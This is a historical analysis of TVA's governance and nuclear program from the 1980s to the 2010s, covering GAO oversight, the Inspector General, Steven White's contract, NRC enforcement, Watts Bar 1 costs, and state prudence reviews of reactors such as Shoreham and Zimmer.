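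In 1989 GAO saw no need for the President to appoint TVA's Inspector General. It based this opinion on the record of a single Inspector General, who had worked with a board that had wanted the office. A later dispute showed the risk more clearly. A TVA trust known as CRS originally had safeguards to make it accountable to TVA. GAO reported in 2000 that the chairman, Craven Crowell, had the trust restructured, which removed all of these safeguards, and made himself head of its management committee for an unlimited term. The Inspector General's office began an audit after receiving an allegation about the trust.

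For part of 1999 Crowell was also the only director in office, according to GAO. The law forbade him to interfere with audits but gave the board general supervision over the Inspector General. In 2000 GAO concluded that the board's power to fire the Inspector General limited his independence.

In November 2000 Congress gave the President the power to appoint TVA's Inspector General, according to TVA OIG's *Why We Do It*. The Senate has to confirm the choice (Congressional Research Service, 2002). TVA's directors could therefore no longer choose or dismiss the person who investigated them. The Inspector General still could not stop a project or order the board to follow a recommendation.

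### What came of the proposals

The table gives the main proposals of these years and how long each took. GAO presented several of them only as options, not as formal recommendations.

| Proposal | First made | Result | Years of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range power plan | November 1978 | TVA said in January 1983 that its power office had a plan | About 4 |
| Annual audit plans and follow-up | March 1982 | TVA had adopted both by April 1983 | About 1 |
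| Inspector General | Bill of 1981–82 | Board created the office in 1985; Congress required it in 1988; President has appointed since 2000 | 3 or 4, then 6 or 7, then 18 or 19 |
| Regular oversight hearings | March 1982 | Not under active consideration in April 1983 | No action after 1 |
| FERC review of rates | March 1982 | Outside review of rates was still only an option in 1995 | No action after 13 |
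| Lower debt ceiling | March 1982 | Congress did not act; ceiling was still $30 billion in 1995 | No action after 13 |
| Larger, part-time board | 1987 | Congress enacted it in 2004 | 17 |

TVA was quickest to adopt proposals that left the board's authority intact. It could improve its audits or write a plan and still decide for itself what to build and what to charge. FERC review or a lower debt ceiling would have reduced that freedom, and TVA opposed both. GAO could not impose them, so they depended on Congress, which had many other concerns. In 1983 GAO wrote that TVA had "an unparalleled degree of latitude" compared with other federal agencies and even private utilities. In 1995 GAO still listed outside approval of TVA's rates and plants, and a larger board, among the options for Congress.

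Publicity arguably changed TVA's behavior even without legal force. After the March 1981 hearing, TVA lowered its forecasts, published the choices it faced, held public meetings and deferred three more reactors. It withdrew bonuses that would have taken senior staff above the federal pay limit, after a public outcry, a GAO advisory opinion questioning their legality, and moves in Congress to stop them. It also changed how it bought coal after GAO found that it had signed contracts in unfavorable market conditions and kept far more coal than planned. By April 1983, these changes had saved or avoided more than $770 million in costs.

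Publicity worked best where TVA also had other reasons to change. Better coal buying saved money without taking any power from the board, and electricity demand was already too weak to justify the deferred reactors. The bonuses are better evidence that publicity could change TVA's behavior, since the directors wanted to pay them, but Congress was also threatening to act.

Local pressure helped too. The Tennessee Valley Energy Coalition, a group of electricity customers, challenged TVA's rates and sued it for postponing interest charges. Facing South's *Taking on TVA* (1983), a sympathetic account, credited the group with winning a series of victories for customers and opening a secretive agency to public scrutiny.

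But much of that access depended on the board's consent. The board had opened its meetings to the public in 1975, and in 1982 GAO pointed out that only a law could guarantee such practices under future directors. Congress did not pass one. According to *TVA must increase N-power to compete* (Paine, 1988), the new chairman, Marvin Runyon, restricted the public's questions at board meetings in early 1988. Mark Siegel of the coalition called it "a significant loss of access for the general public."

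## 1986–1996: The recovery under Steven White and the completion of Watts Bar 1

Once its five reactors were shut, TVA had to convince the NRC that it had managers who could run them safely. In October 1985 the engineering firm Stone & Webster offered to send eight consultants to review the nuclear program. The firm expected to find the trouble spots and then win a contract to repair them, according to Dumaine (1986) in Fortune. TVA's board accepted the offer. Waters, one of the directors, said the head of the NRC had told the board that it would have to change TVA's top management.

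Steven White led the consultants. He had left the Navy in January 1985 to grow soybeans in Virginia, but soon tired of farming. A small consulting group that placed retired nuclear Navy officers with power companies found him a job at Stone & Webster. In January 1986, TVA's board gave him authority over all its nuclear work.

The NRC had no formal say in whom TVA hired, but it could keep the reactors shut until it trusted the people in charge. It still had this influence in 1988, when TVA had to give it 30 days' notice before permanently replacing a senior nuclear manager.

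### A contract around the salary limit

Under the TVA Act, no regular employee could earn more than a director, and a director earned $72,300. TVA therefore called White a "loaned employee," left him on Stone & Webster's payroll, and paid the firm $29,600 a month for his services, or $355,200 a year.

In a June 1986 legal opinion, GAO concluded that this was an improper contract that circumvented the salary limit. GAO considered White a TVA employee because he worked under TVA's direction in one of its management jobs. TVA replied that the limit did not apply because he was not a "regular" employee. GAO's opinion was only advisory, and White stayed in the job.

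The legal limit on TVA salaries made it hard to hire anyone suitable. GAO looked at eight private utilities and found that the executives who seemed to run their power or nuclear operations earned $138,040 on average. The lowest-paid earned $87,000, more than TVA could offer. But TVA was paying over two and a half times that average for White, nearly as much as the average of $383,052 that 12 private utilities paid their top executives. GAO acknowledged that his job might be harder than theirs, since all of TVA's reactors were shut down.

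TVA also agreed to cover any claims arising from White's work. GAO found similar terms in TVA's other contracts, although some excluded gross negligence or willful misconduct.

White soon brought in more managers on the same basis. By September 1986 TVA had 25 besides White and was paying between $118,416 and $250,000 a year for each. GAO thought these arrangements questionable too.

| Employer | Loaned managers | Examples of their jobs at TVA |
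|---|---|---|
| Bechtel | 9 | Site director at Browns Ferry; director of nuclear construction |
| Stone & Webster | 8 | White; directors of nuclear engineering and quality assurance |
| General Electric | 4 | Director of nuclear safety and licensing |
| Management Analysis Company | 2 | Manager of equipment qualification at Browns Ferry |
| Westinghouse | 1 | Site director at Watts Bar |
| Ebasco | 1 | Deputy director of nuclear engineering |
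| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety body | 1 | Head of the Nuclear Manager's Review Group |

TVA's nuclear office had more than 1,960 contractor personnel under 753 contracts. They brought experience that TVA badly needed, but many of them were acting as the owner, so they did not provide the check that an owner gets from hiring an outside builder. A manager on loan from Bechtel or Stone & Webster might have to decide whether TVA needed more of his employer's services, and the site director at Watts Bar came from the company that had supplied the plant's reactors.

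In 1986 White asked for a $40,200 contract for Stone & Webster to review TVA's plans for answering an NRC letter about Watts Bar. According to a chronology in NRC files, TVA's general counsel, Sanger, advised him to take no part in any Stone & Webster contract that the board had not specifically cleared.

Sanger told NRC investigators that he had also argued with the board about White's own contract. Only one director, Richard Freeman, agreed with him, so Sanger referred the matter to the federal Office of Government Ethics and to TVA's new Inspector General. The ethics office raised conflict-of-interest issues, and in the autumn of 1986 White took a leave of absence until they could be resolved. He was running the nuclear program again by November 1987.

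The GAO opinion that criticized White's contract also found that certain payments to the Inspector General were salary and came under the same limit. The Inspector General nevertheless criticized the board that October for how it had hired a nuclear adviser, almost certainly White.

### The letter about Watts Bar

TVA's own safety reviewers had told an NRC commissioner that construction at Watts Bar broke federal quality assurance rules, and on January 3, 1986, the NRC asked whether TVA agreed. TVA had to either admit that the plant did not qualify for a license or contradict its own experts. White signed the reply less than three months after he took the job, and it caused him more trouble than any other letter he signed.

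White replied for TVA on March 20. He wrote that he had found "no pervasive breakdown" of the quality assurance program and that TVA had fixed or would fix all the problems people had identified. He concluded that the overall program complied with the rules. By this reasoning, a plant could have many defects and still comply if they were not "pervasive" and the owner promised to fix them.

On June 5 TVA sent a clarification that left out part of this statement, apparently the conclusion about overall compliance. TVA also explained that it had checked its answer by having one group of outsiders review each of the safety staff's concerns and a second group of highly experienced outside experts review the first group's findings.

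The NRC's Office of Investigations concluded that White had knowingly made false statements in both letters and then lied to its investigators. In May 1988 lawyers for White and TVA sent the commissioners a long rebuttal. The table lists the four alleged lies to investigators and the lawyers' replies.

| Subject of White's testimony | Investigators' objection | Lawyers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| A call with NRC Commissioner James Asselstine about the letter | Asselstine did not remember it | Phone records showed a call of about 15 minutes on March 19 |
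| A call with Hugh Thompson, an NRC official | Thompson did not remember it | White had phone records and notes made at the time |
| The meaning of "pervasive" | White's quality director had given him a dictionary definition, "extending into all parts," in February | That talk took place in May; in March White meant the term as NRC rulings used it |
| The second group of experts | White's advisers did not describe their work as a review of the first group's findings | They had reviewed the final product, though not as a formal group |

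The phone records are good evidence that White did not invent the two calls, but they do not show what anyone said. The lawyers had a weaker case on the second group of experts. They conceded that TVA had never formally designated such a group and that its members had produced no formal findings, but the June letter had given the impression of an organized, two-stage review.

The investigators also said that White knew about quality problems that outside consultants had found during a two-week assessment in November 1985. The lawyers denied it. But the assessment's date and length match those of the review that White had led for Stone & Webster. If it was the same review, he almost certainly knew what it found.

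People at the NRC disagreed about the case. Three former NRC managers who had overseen TVA gave sworn statements that the March letter was not false. A trade newsletter reported in December 1986 that an NRC review had found TVA's answers to the safety staff sufficient. Myers disputed this on behalf of a House committee in *NRC Review of TVA's March 20, 1986 Appendix B Letter* (1986). The committee had concluded that TVA had not dealt with the staff's concerns. TVA's chairman, Charles Dean, called the NRC's investigation incomplete and questionable (The Tennessean, *Dean blasts NRC probe of N-czar*, 1987). By then the NRC had sent its findings to the Justice Department.

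The NRC decided its own case in October 1988. On October 3, its enforcement office proposed fining TVA $160,000, according to an NRC list of records requests. The commissioners rejected the fine but accepted the staff's other findings, according to a reporter's request to the NRC for their votes. The NRC later confirmed that the formal notice to TVA, dated October 21, concerned the June letter rather than the March one. The NRC found that White had made the statement about outside experts with "careless disregard" for the truth and that his testimony was false, according to the summary in its catalogue.

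The commissioners rebuked White for describing the review carelessly, a lesser charge than lying about the plant. The NRC later sent TVA a restated version of the violation and asked for no further reply. White kept objecting to how the agency had described him in other cases. In December 1990 the NRC's chairman told him that its enforcement actions against TVA were final.

Even the proposed fine was less than half of what TVA paid each year for White, and TVA's customers would have paid it. White was already leaving when the notice arrived. TVA had told the NRC in September that Oliver Kingsley would succeed him.

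The NRC separately investigated two 1985 letters in which TVA had certified that Watts Bar was ready to load fuel (NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant*). TVA sent both before White arrived.

### What the recovery changed

White's appointment put one person in charge of work that TVA had divided among several offices. This made it easier to settle arguments and to know whom to blame. It also worried Representative Dingell, who asked the NRC in March 1986 whether any other utility had given its nuclear manager such total authority.

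The Nuclear Safety Review Staff, which White now controlled, was struggling before he arrived. A consultant reported to him in March 1986 that its members were skilled investigators but "polarized internally" over how to get managers to act on their findings. They believed that neither top management nor the people running the plants had tried hard enough. White planned to cut the group from 35 professionals to 28 and have it examine only large, difficult subjects. Its first review covered maintenance at Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, and checked whether managers had followed the staff's July 1985 advice. The staff borrowed seven supervisors and managers from TVA's plants and maintenance organizations for the review. They knew the work well, but some were in effect helping to assess their own departments.

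White took employee complaints away from the reviewers altogether. In February 1986 he set up a new program, whose head reported directly to him, with a full-time representative at each nuclear site. Employees no longer had to wait for outside interviewers to visit, but they now had to trust TVA itself, whereas the outside firm had kept names in files that TVA could not open.

TVA's lawyers gave them some reason not to. When an employee complained of punishment for raising a safety concern, the Labor Department investigated, and TVA appealed every decision that went against it. Sanger told the NRC's commissioners in April 1986 that TVA needed the appeals to gather the facts. The NRC's *Notice of Violation*, issued in February 1990, found that his real reason was a belief that the Labor Department's investigators were biased. His office had already gathered substantial evidence about individual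 supervisors. The NRC called his answers so misleading and incomplete "as to be deliberately false."

Sanger had also told investigators that, to his knowledge, nobody in his office had ever refused to share information about harassment with the Inspector General. But he himself had said he would withhold it until the appeals were over. The Inspector General had a right to all of TVA's records, but the general counsel could still delay him in these cases. The NRC found too little evidence to conclude that White had intentionally misled it about the complaints, but it found that Sanger had testified falsely to the commissioners about whether the contracts of White and his key advisers were legal, an issue he had been privately arguing about with the board.

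TVA found a better way to separate quality from schedule at Watts Bar. According to a TVA presentation to the NRC, it set up a team to re-examine the whole plant and barred anyone responsible for running the site, or for its cost and schedule, from joining. The team still reported to the head of nuclear power, but unlike the safety staff in 1985, its members did not have to think about the start-up date.

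### The restarts

Sequoyah restarted first. The NRC's *Revised Safety Evaluation on the Tennessee Valley Authority Sequoyah Nuclear Performance Plan*, sent to White in 1988, covered subjects including control of design changes, structural and electrical calculations, fire protection and proof that equipment would survive an accident. The plant had shut down in 1985 because of doubts about that proof. The NRC found that TVA had finished everything the plan required before restart.

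TVA gives the following years for the restarts.

| Reactor | Returned to service | Time shut |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoyah 1 and 2 | 1988 | About 3 years |
| Browns Ferry 2 | 1991 | About 6 years |
| Browns Ferry 3 | 1995 | About 10 years |

Browns Ferry 3 was out of service for longer than the eight years it had run commercially before the shutdown. Its recovery cost far more than TVA had planned. GAO found that the estimated cost of returning it to commercial operation rose by about $1.2 billion between 1990 and 1994. In 1994 TVA was spending $2 million a day on Browns Ferry 3 and Watts Bar 1 together, or about $730 million a year. TVA left Browns Ferry 1 shut until 2007.

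### Finishing Watts Bar 1

TVA certified Watts Bar 1 as ready for fuel in 1985, but then spent another decade on it, carrying out 28 corrective programs and replacing 457 miles of cable. Such work is slow in a nearly finished plant because crews have to reach cables through walls and equipment already in place, then produce new records to prove that the replacements are sound.

In 1990 TVA expected Watts Bar 1 to cost $5.2 billion in total. By 1994 the estimate had risen by almost a third to $6.8 billion, or about $5,800 per kilowatt. The first estimate for Bellefonte, which TVA ordered in the same month as Watts Bar, had been $277 per kilowatt. Two decades of inflation account for part of the difference.

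TVA argued that finishing the unit was still cheap. It counted only the $515 million left to spend and assumed a capacity factor of 76 percent, meaning that over time the reactor would produce 76 percent of what it could at constant full power. On that basis, the unit's electricity would cost 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. GAO recalculated the cost under two less favorable scenarios and got 2.8 and 5.6 cents.

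TVA was right to leave out what it had already spent. If the $515 million was part of the $6.8 billion total, TVA had already spent about $6.3 billion. It could not recover this money by cancelling the reactor, and its customers would owe the debt either way. The board therefore had to compare the remaining cost of Watts Bar 1, including fuel and staff, with the cost of getting the same power elsewhere.

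A rough calculation shows how much this choice matters. At a 76 percent capacity factor, the unit would produce about 7.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If TVA recovered its construction spending over 40 years at an interest rate of 3 percent above inflation, the last $515 million would add only about 0.3 cents to each kilowatt-hour, so most of the 2.1 cents would be the cost of running the plant. The earlier $6.3 billion would add another 3.5 cents and bring the total to 5.6 cents, GAO's higher figure. At 8 percent interest, the total would be nearly 9 cents.

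A director deciding in 1994 whether to finish the reactor needed the lower figure, while someone asking whether TVA should ever have built it needs the higher one.

The capacity factor also mattered, because a reactor that runs less spreads its fixed costs over fewer kilowatt-hours. If all the costs were fixed, a drop from 76 to 57 percent would raise the cost per kilowatt-hour from 2.1 cents to 2.8. TVA could not easily dismiss the possibility of such a drop, since all five of its working reactors had been shut for years after 1985.

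### When every decision to continue looks right

Ignoring past spending works only if the estimate of the remaining cost is roughly correct. Suppose a reactor will be worth $3 billion to customers once finished. The owner believes that finishing it will cost $1 billion, so it goes ahead. After spending that money, it finds that the work will take another $1 billion. That is still less than $3 billion, so it goes ahead again. If the owner spends $1 billion four times in this way, it has spent $4 billion on a plant worth $3 billion, although each decision made sense given the estimate at the time. With an accurate estimate at the start, it would not have gone ahead.

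The test also gets easier to pass as a project goes on, because the remaining cost usually shrinks while the value of the finished plant stays about the same. Each overrun becomes past spending, which the owner correctly ignores at the next decision.

An owner can protect itself by checking how far off its earlier estimates were and allowing for a similar error in the current one. At Watts Bar the estimated total cost had risen by $1.6 billion in four years, more than three times the $515 million that TVA now said it had left to spend. Another overrun of that size would have added about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour at 3 percent interest, bringing the price to about 3 cents. Whether this was still a good price depended on the alternatives. GAO noted that many other utilities were building cheaper gas plants or buying power from outside suppliers.

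It helps if someone other than the builder makes this adjustment, because the builder has usually promised that the latest estimate is final. GAO published its test only in August 1995, when TVA had spent over 90 percent of the money and expected the unit to be in commercial operation within six months. By then even a skeptical reviewer might have told TVA to finish, so the same calculation would have been far more useful in 1986 or 1990.

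### How the unit has performed

Watts Bar 1 began commercial operation in 1996, 23 years after TVA started building it, and performed well in the years that followed. It ran for more than 500 days without stopping before a shutdown in 2000. In 2010 its capacity factor was 99 percent, the sixth best of the country's 104 reactors, according to a trade magazine that TVA cites. TVA's reactors as a group averaged 89 percent from 2006 to 2010, and the lowest figure for any of them in fiscal 2011 was 78 percent. TVA had assumed 76 percent for Watts Bar 1, which looks cautious in hindsight.

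Fuel, operation and maintenance at TVA's nuclear plants cost less than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010, compared with more than 3 cents for coal. This supports the decision to spend the last $515 million, but is much weaker support for spending the first $6.3 billion, because the figures exclude construction costs and the interest on them.

The unit has had more trouble with safety management. In March 2016 the NRC wrote to TVA that some operations employees at Watts Bar might not feel comfortable raising safety concerns, and after mediation in June 2017 it issued an order in which TVA agreed to a long list of corrections (Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*). In March 2020 the NRC listed 12 apparent violations related to events at unit 1. That October, NRC (2020) announced penalties of $903,471 for events during and after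 a 2015 reactor start-up, and cited two managers and an operator individually.

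## The 1980s: How state commissions judged private utilities' reactor costs

TVA's customers had to pay for Watts Bar 1 whether or not TVA had managed the work well. Private utilities were also finishing reactors for many times their first estimates, but a state commission could investigate whether a company had wasted money and forbid it to charge customers for any waste it found. Regulators called the investigation a prudence review and the excluded amount a disallowance.

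Commissions had seldom used this power before. In *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s*, Burns, Poling and colleagues (1985) counted 42 state cases between 1974 and 1983 that relied heavily on the idea of prudence, compared with nine in the previous 30 years. A utility ordering a reactor in the 1960s therefore had little reason to expect that anyone would later examine its records.

By the 1980s private utilities had much more to lose from a commission's ruling, because unfinished construction had grown from 8 percent of the value of their electric plant in 1967 to 36 percent in 1983. If a commission refused to let a utility charge customers for a large plant, the loss could bankrupt the company.

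### How a review worked

A review usually began when a utility asked for higher rates to pay for a new plant, which required the commission to add the plant's cost to the utility's rate base, the total investment on which it could earn a regulated profit. The commission first presumed that the utility had spent the money sensibly. Challengers had to produce evidence that raised serious doubt, such as a very large cost overrun that the utility could not explain, or the NRC's refusal to license the plant because of poor quality assurance. The utility then had to prove that its decisions had been sound.

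States differed on how much evidence was needed to cast doubt on a utility's spending. In a 1978 Michigan case, an overrun alone was enough. In 1981, Florida's commission refused to doubt a company's spending merely because similar reactors elsewhere had cost less.

The commission's staff or outside consultants then examined whether senior managers had received accurate information, whether contracts gave builders a reason to save money, and whether anyone had acted when work fell behind schedule. They also had to estimate how much each mistake had cost, which was often harder than finding it. A late delivery might cost almost nothing if workers had other work to do. But if it delayed the jobs that determined the finishing date, the owner would pay extra interest and wages until the plant was ready.

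The commission judged each decision by what a reasonable manager would have done with the information available at the time, and it was not supposed to use hindsight. Investigators could not, for instance, test a 1970 forecast with a computer model that nobody had in 1970. At Florida Power's Crystal River 3 reactor, a hook that workers had not checked failed and dropped a 2,000-pound test weight onto nuclear fuel. Florida's Supreme Court overturned the finding against the company because it thought the commission had judged the company by the accident instead of by what the company should have known beforehand.

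A utility could not always excuse its conduct by showing that other utilities did the same. In a 1984 federal case over a nuclear project, an administrative law judge held that an industry could not set its own standard by having every company adopt careless methods. New York's commission also expected unusual care from companies building reactors, because mistakes were so expensive and the materials so dangerous.

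Many commissions separately asked whether a plant was "used and useful," meaning roughly that it was serving customers. A reactor could pass this test as soon as it ran, even if its owner had wasted a billion dollars through bad management. A company that began a reactor for good reasons and canceled it promptly when demand fell could still fail, because the plant never produced power. Burns and colleagues found that few commissions relied on prudence alone.

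After the review, the commission decided how much of the cost customers would pay. The company could appeal to the state courts, and so could a consumer advocate who thought the commission had been too generous to the company.

### Who paid for a billion-dollar mistake

Suppose a private utility finishes a $4 billion reactor and its state commission finds that $1 billion of the cost was imprudent. The commission lets the utility recover the other $3 billion from customers over 40 years, plus a 10 percent annual return on the unpaid balance. TVA finances the same reactor with 8 percent bonds. The table shows the first year's charges, excluding fuel, staff and taxes.

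| | Private utility, no disallowance | Private utility, $1 billion disallowed | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost that customers must repay | $4 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| First year's depreciation | $100 million | $75 million | $100 million |
| First year's return or interest | $400 million | $300 million | $320 million |
| First year's charge to customers | $500 million | $375 million | $420 million |
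| Loss to shareholders | None | $1 billion | TVA has none |

The disallowance saves the private utility's customers $125 million in the first year. The utility's shareholders lose $1 billion, less whatever the company saves in taxes. If they had $2 billion invested, they lose half of it before the tax savings, and they have good reason to replace the managers.

TVA's customers pay for the whole reactor, including the mistakes. They still pay less than a private utility's customers do when the state commission disallows nothing, because TVA borrows cheaply and does not have to earn a profit for shareholders. TVA could therefore waste as much as a private company and still charge less, which is the weakness in Wagner's 1970 argument that low prices were the real test of regulation.

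For cancelled plants, Pennsylvania's commission often let a company recover sensible spending over several years, but without a return on the money. A company recovering $1 billion over ten years would receive $100 million a year. To investors who require a 10 percent return, those payments would be worth only about $614 million at the start, so shareholders would lose nearly $400 million even though their managers did nothing wrong. If TVA cancelled the same project, its customers would repay the $1 billion with interest.

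### Fermi 2, Shoreham and Zimmer

Michigan's investigation of Fermi 2, a reactor southwest of Detroit, was comparatively restrained. The state had no power to approve an electric plant before construction, so its commission could not examine whether customers needed the reactor until it was nearly finished. A team of seven examined the need for the plant, then compared its cost with those of similar reactors. The team would have stopped there if the cost had been near or below the average.

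They then made more than 440 requests for information and interviewed people ranging from senior managers to foremen. The staff recommended disallowing $365 million of an expected cost of $3.075 billion, or about 12 percent. Delays accounted for roughly $122 million of this, and the rest came from smaller mistakes in supervision and management.

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) fared much worse with Shoreham, its reactor on the north shore of Long Island. In 1969 it expected the plant to cost $261 million. By June 1985 the estimate was $4.2 billion, about 16 times as much, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

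New York's investigators started small and expanded their work as they found problems. They eventually had 18 full-time staff, another 15 people on call, and a computer index to more than 1.5 million pages of records on microfilm. They reported serious mismanagement throughout the project. The emergency diesel generators, which power the safety systems if the plant loses its normal electricity, caused the longest delay. Problems with buying, making, testing and installing them had added an estimated $500 million to the project's cost.

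The staff recommended excluding $1.55 billion. LILCO insisted that all its decisions had been prudent but offered to have shareholders contribute $250 million to settle the matter. The commission had meanwhile approved emergency financing so that the company could repay $90 million of bonds due in September 1984. It was helping to keep LILCO solvent while deciding whether to impose a loss many times larger, and it made clear that the financing did not limit what it could disallow.

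In June 1985 the commission barred LILCO from charging customers for about $1.35 billion of Shoreham's cost. The commission said this was more than any American regulator had ever refused a utility for a power plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry* reported that the company and its stockholders would have to absorb the sum. Judge Yesawich (1987), writing for a state appeals court, put the amount at about $1.395 billion and recorded that four commissioners had supported it, while three dissenters wanted to exclude at least $1.875 billion. Both sides had examined the same 1.5 million pages.

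Shoreham never ran commercially. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, the state legislature responded to public demand in 1986 by creating the Long Island Power Authority and empowering it to close the plant, which LILCO said had cost $5.6 billion. In 1989 LILCO agreed to hand over the reactor for a token price in return for a series of rate increases. Customers therefore paid for much of a plant that gave them no electricity. The commission had shown that it could impose an enormous loss on shareholders, but it could not let the company collapse while a million households depended on it.

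Ohio hired consultants to examine Zimmer, a reactor that Cincinnati Gas and Electric was building with two partners. In 1981 the NRC had demanded immediate corrections to the plant's quality assurance, including a new review of everything its own quality inspectors had checked. The consultants read 11 books and 99 articles to define mismanagement, then scored the company's managers from zero for good management to three for a failure of management. An average of two or more counted as mismanagement.

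The consultants thought middle managers had failed in all seven areas, including scheduling, engineering and quality control. They thought senior managers had failed on quality assurance and on controlling costs after the NRC's letter, but had managed the cost of a redesigned containment well.

The investigators attributed $1.7 billion of the reactor's expected $3.3 billion cost to mismanagement. If the owners cancelled the reactor, the investigators would attribute all $1.7 billion already spent to mismanagement. If the owners converted it to burn coal, as they eventually did, the figure would be $1.3 billion. The scores used to judge the managers were subjective, and a slightly different scale could have cleared some of them. Even so, the investigation gave Ohio a public account of what had gone wrong and an estimate of what customers should not have to pay.

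| Reactor | Expected cost | Amount blamed on the owner | Share | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 2 | $3.075 billion | $365 million | 12 percent | Staff recommendation |
| Shoreham | $4.2 billion | $1.395 billion | 33 percent | Commission's decision |
| Zimmer | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 52 percent | Consultants' estimate |

These were among the most troubled reactors in the country, so they are not typical.

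### When the owner did nothing wrong

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a harder case in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), in which utilities had lost money on reactors despite making sensible decisions. In 1967, Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power joined three other utilities in planning seven large reactors. The group cancelled four of them in 1980, after the oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island had changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power. Duquesne had spent $34.7 million on those four, and Pennsylvania Power $9.6 million.

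Pennsylvania's commission waited for an investigation before deciding who should pay. The investigation found that the companies had been right to start in 1967, could not have predicted what followed, and had stopped at the proper time. The commission therefore let them recover their costs over ten years, the same period TVA used for its eight cancelled reactors.

A Pennsylvania law that took effect on December 30, 1982, about a month before Duquesne's rate case ended, forbade utilities to charge customers for a plant until it was "used and useful in service to the public." The state commission thought it could still let the companies recover what they had spent, as long as they earned no profit on it. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court disagreed and barred any recovery.

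The companies argued that Pennsylvania had taken their property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the constitutionality of a rate order depends on its total effect, not the method behind each item. Duquesne's loss was only about 1.9 percent of its rate base and would reduce the revenue the commission had allowed it by 0.4 percent a year. The company could still earn 16.14 percent on its shareholders' investment. Nobody had argued that the lower rates threatened either company's finances.

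The ruling gave states broad freedom to make shareholders pay for failed plants, but the Court warned that a state could not arbitrarily switch between rate-setting methods so that investors bore the losses on bad plants and never received the gains on good ones. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two others, added that courts might have to count all prudent spending when deciding whether a company's overall return was fair. The Court did not decide what would happen if a similar rule wiped out a third of a company's investment.

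Customers pay for this protection by giving shareholders extra money in good years to bear losses in bad ones. Investors who may lose money on a sensible project will want a higher return, and the Court presumed that Pennsylvania's commission had allowed for this. TVA's customers paid no such premium, but they had no one to share the loss when TVA cancelled almost half of its reactors.

In October 1985 Pennsylvania's legislature again allowed companies to recover prudent spending on cancelled plants, but the change came too late to help Duquesne.

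### Whether reviews improved decisions

A disallowance can shift a loss from customers to shareholders without preventing it. For reviews to prevent losses, managers have to expect them while they can still change course. Utility managers could hardly have expected a review when they ordered their reactors, because prudence cases were so rare then. The five companies in Duquesne's group, all under state regulation, planned seven reactors in 1967 on the same kind of forecast that TVA was using. They eventually cancelled a larger share of their reactors than TVA did.

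Regulation more plausibly affected when companies stopped. Duquesne and Pennsylvania Power had together spent only $44 million when their group cancelled its four reactors. TVA did not start cancelling until 1982, and its eight cancelled units cost almost $5 billion. But the Pennsylvania companies were much smaller than TVA and owned only part of their project, so they may have stopped because they lacked money, whatever they expected their commission to do.

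Several commissions held that a company could be right to start a plant and still act imprudently by failing to cancel it later, which gave managers a direct reason to keep reconsidering the project. When an owner ignores past spending, each decision to continue can look right. A commission could address this problem by going back to the years when stopping would still have saved a lot of money and asking what the owner should have concluded from its estimates then.

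Regulation could also encourage a private utility to build too much. A company earned its return on whatever the commission admitted to its rate base, so a larger plant could mean a larger profit. Economists had been making this point since the early 1960s. Some later argued that disallowances could sometimes make the problem worse, because a company with a lower return might invest more to make up for it. TVA had no shareholders seeking profit, but its managers and engineers had other reasons to want more plants.

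The opposite danger was that commissions would deter companies from building plants that customers needed. A large reactor is worth little if its owner cannot sell the power. A commission could let a company spend billions of dollars on one and then refuse to let it recover the money from customers, knowing that the company could not move the plant elsewhere. Economists call this regulatory opportunism. Burns and colleagues worried in 1985 that regular, strict use of the prudence test could lead utilities to invest as little as possible. They also thought builders might demand higher prices to cover the risk of lawsuits.

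Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, looked for this effect in utilities' later investment. They compared companies that had suffered disallowances in the 1980s with companies that had not but were regulated by the same commissions. If a commission was exploiting the companies it regulated, the others should have feared being next and cut their investment too, whereas well-run companies had less to fear if it was punishing one company for bad management. The study found little evidence of opportunism.

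The study's result helps answer the claim that commissions simply seized an opportunity to make shareholders pay. But a commission could penalize the right company and still act ten years too late. The result also does not show that utilities built their later plants more cheaply. Hardly any American utility ordered another reactor for decades, so there was little chance to find out whether they had learned to manage one.

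Shoreham casts doubt on the idea that state regulation would have controlled TVA's reactor costs. LILCO began building Shoreham in 1973, the same year TVA began Watts Bar 1. Shoreham was finished by the mid-1980s but never operated commercially, while Watts Bar 1 took until 1996 and went on to produce electricity. Shoreham cost $5.6 billion for about 820 megawatts, or roughly $6,800 per kilowatt, compared with $5,800 at Watts Bar 1. The difference would be greater after adjusting for inflation, because LILCO spent its money earlier.

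Shoreham shows that having shareholders and a powerful commission did not reliably prevent a financial disaster. But one expensive private reactor cannot settle whether ownership affected costs. A fair comparison would need many plants and would have to account for their size, design and construction start date, since new safety rules arrived when some reactors were half-built and barely affected others.

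### A public builder that defaulted

The Washington Public Power Supply System resembled TVA more closely than the private utilities did. It was a joint agency of public utilities in Washington State, and in the 1970s it set out to build five reactors at once. It had no shareholders, and no state commission reviewed its costs. Its member utilities set their own rates.

Bonneville, the federal power agency, backed most of the debt for Washington's first three reactors but none for the other two. For those two, 88 public utilities in the Northwest had signed contracts promising to pay their shares of the cost whether or not the reactors ever ran. Lenders relied on that promise when they bought the bonds.

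The estimated cost of all five reactors rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. By 1981 the agency could not raise the money to continue with the last two, and it cancelled them in January 1982. In June 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign such contracts. The agency defaulted that summer on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal bond default in the country's history. It completed only one of the five reactors.

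The agency made many of the same mistakes as TVA, including trusting forecasts of fast growth and starting more reactors than it could manage. But it eventually had to stop building the two unsupported reactors when lenders would no longer supply enough money, an outside check that TVA never faced.

They were still very late. Lenders had bought more than $2 billion of bonds for two reactors that were never finished, apparently because they relied more on the local utilities' promise to pay than on studying the plants. This undercuts Senator Bass's 1966 argument that nobody would buy TVA's bonds if TVA were not financially sound, because people will lend to an unsound project if they believe someone else has to repay them.

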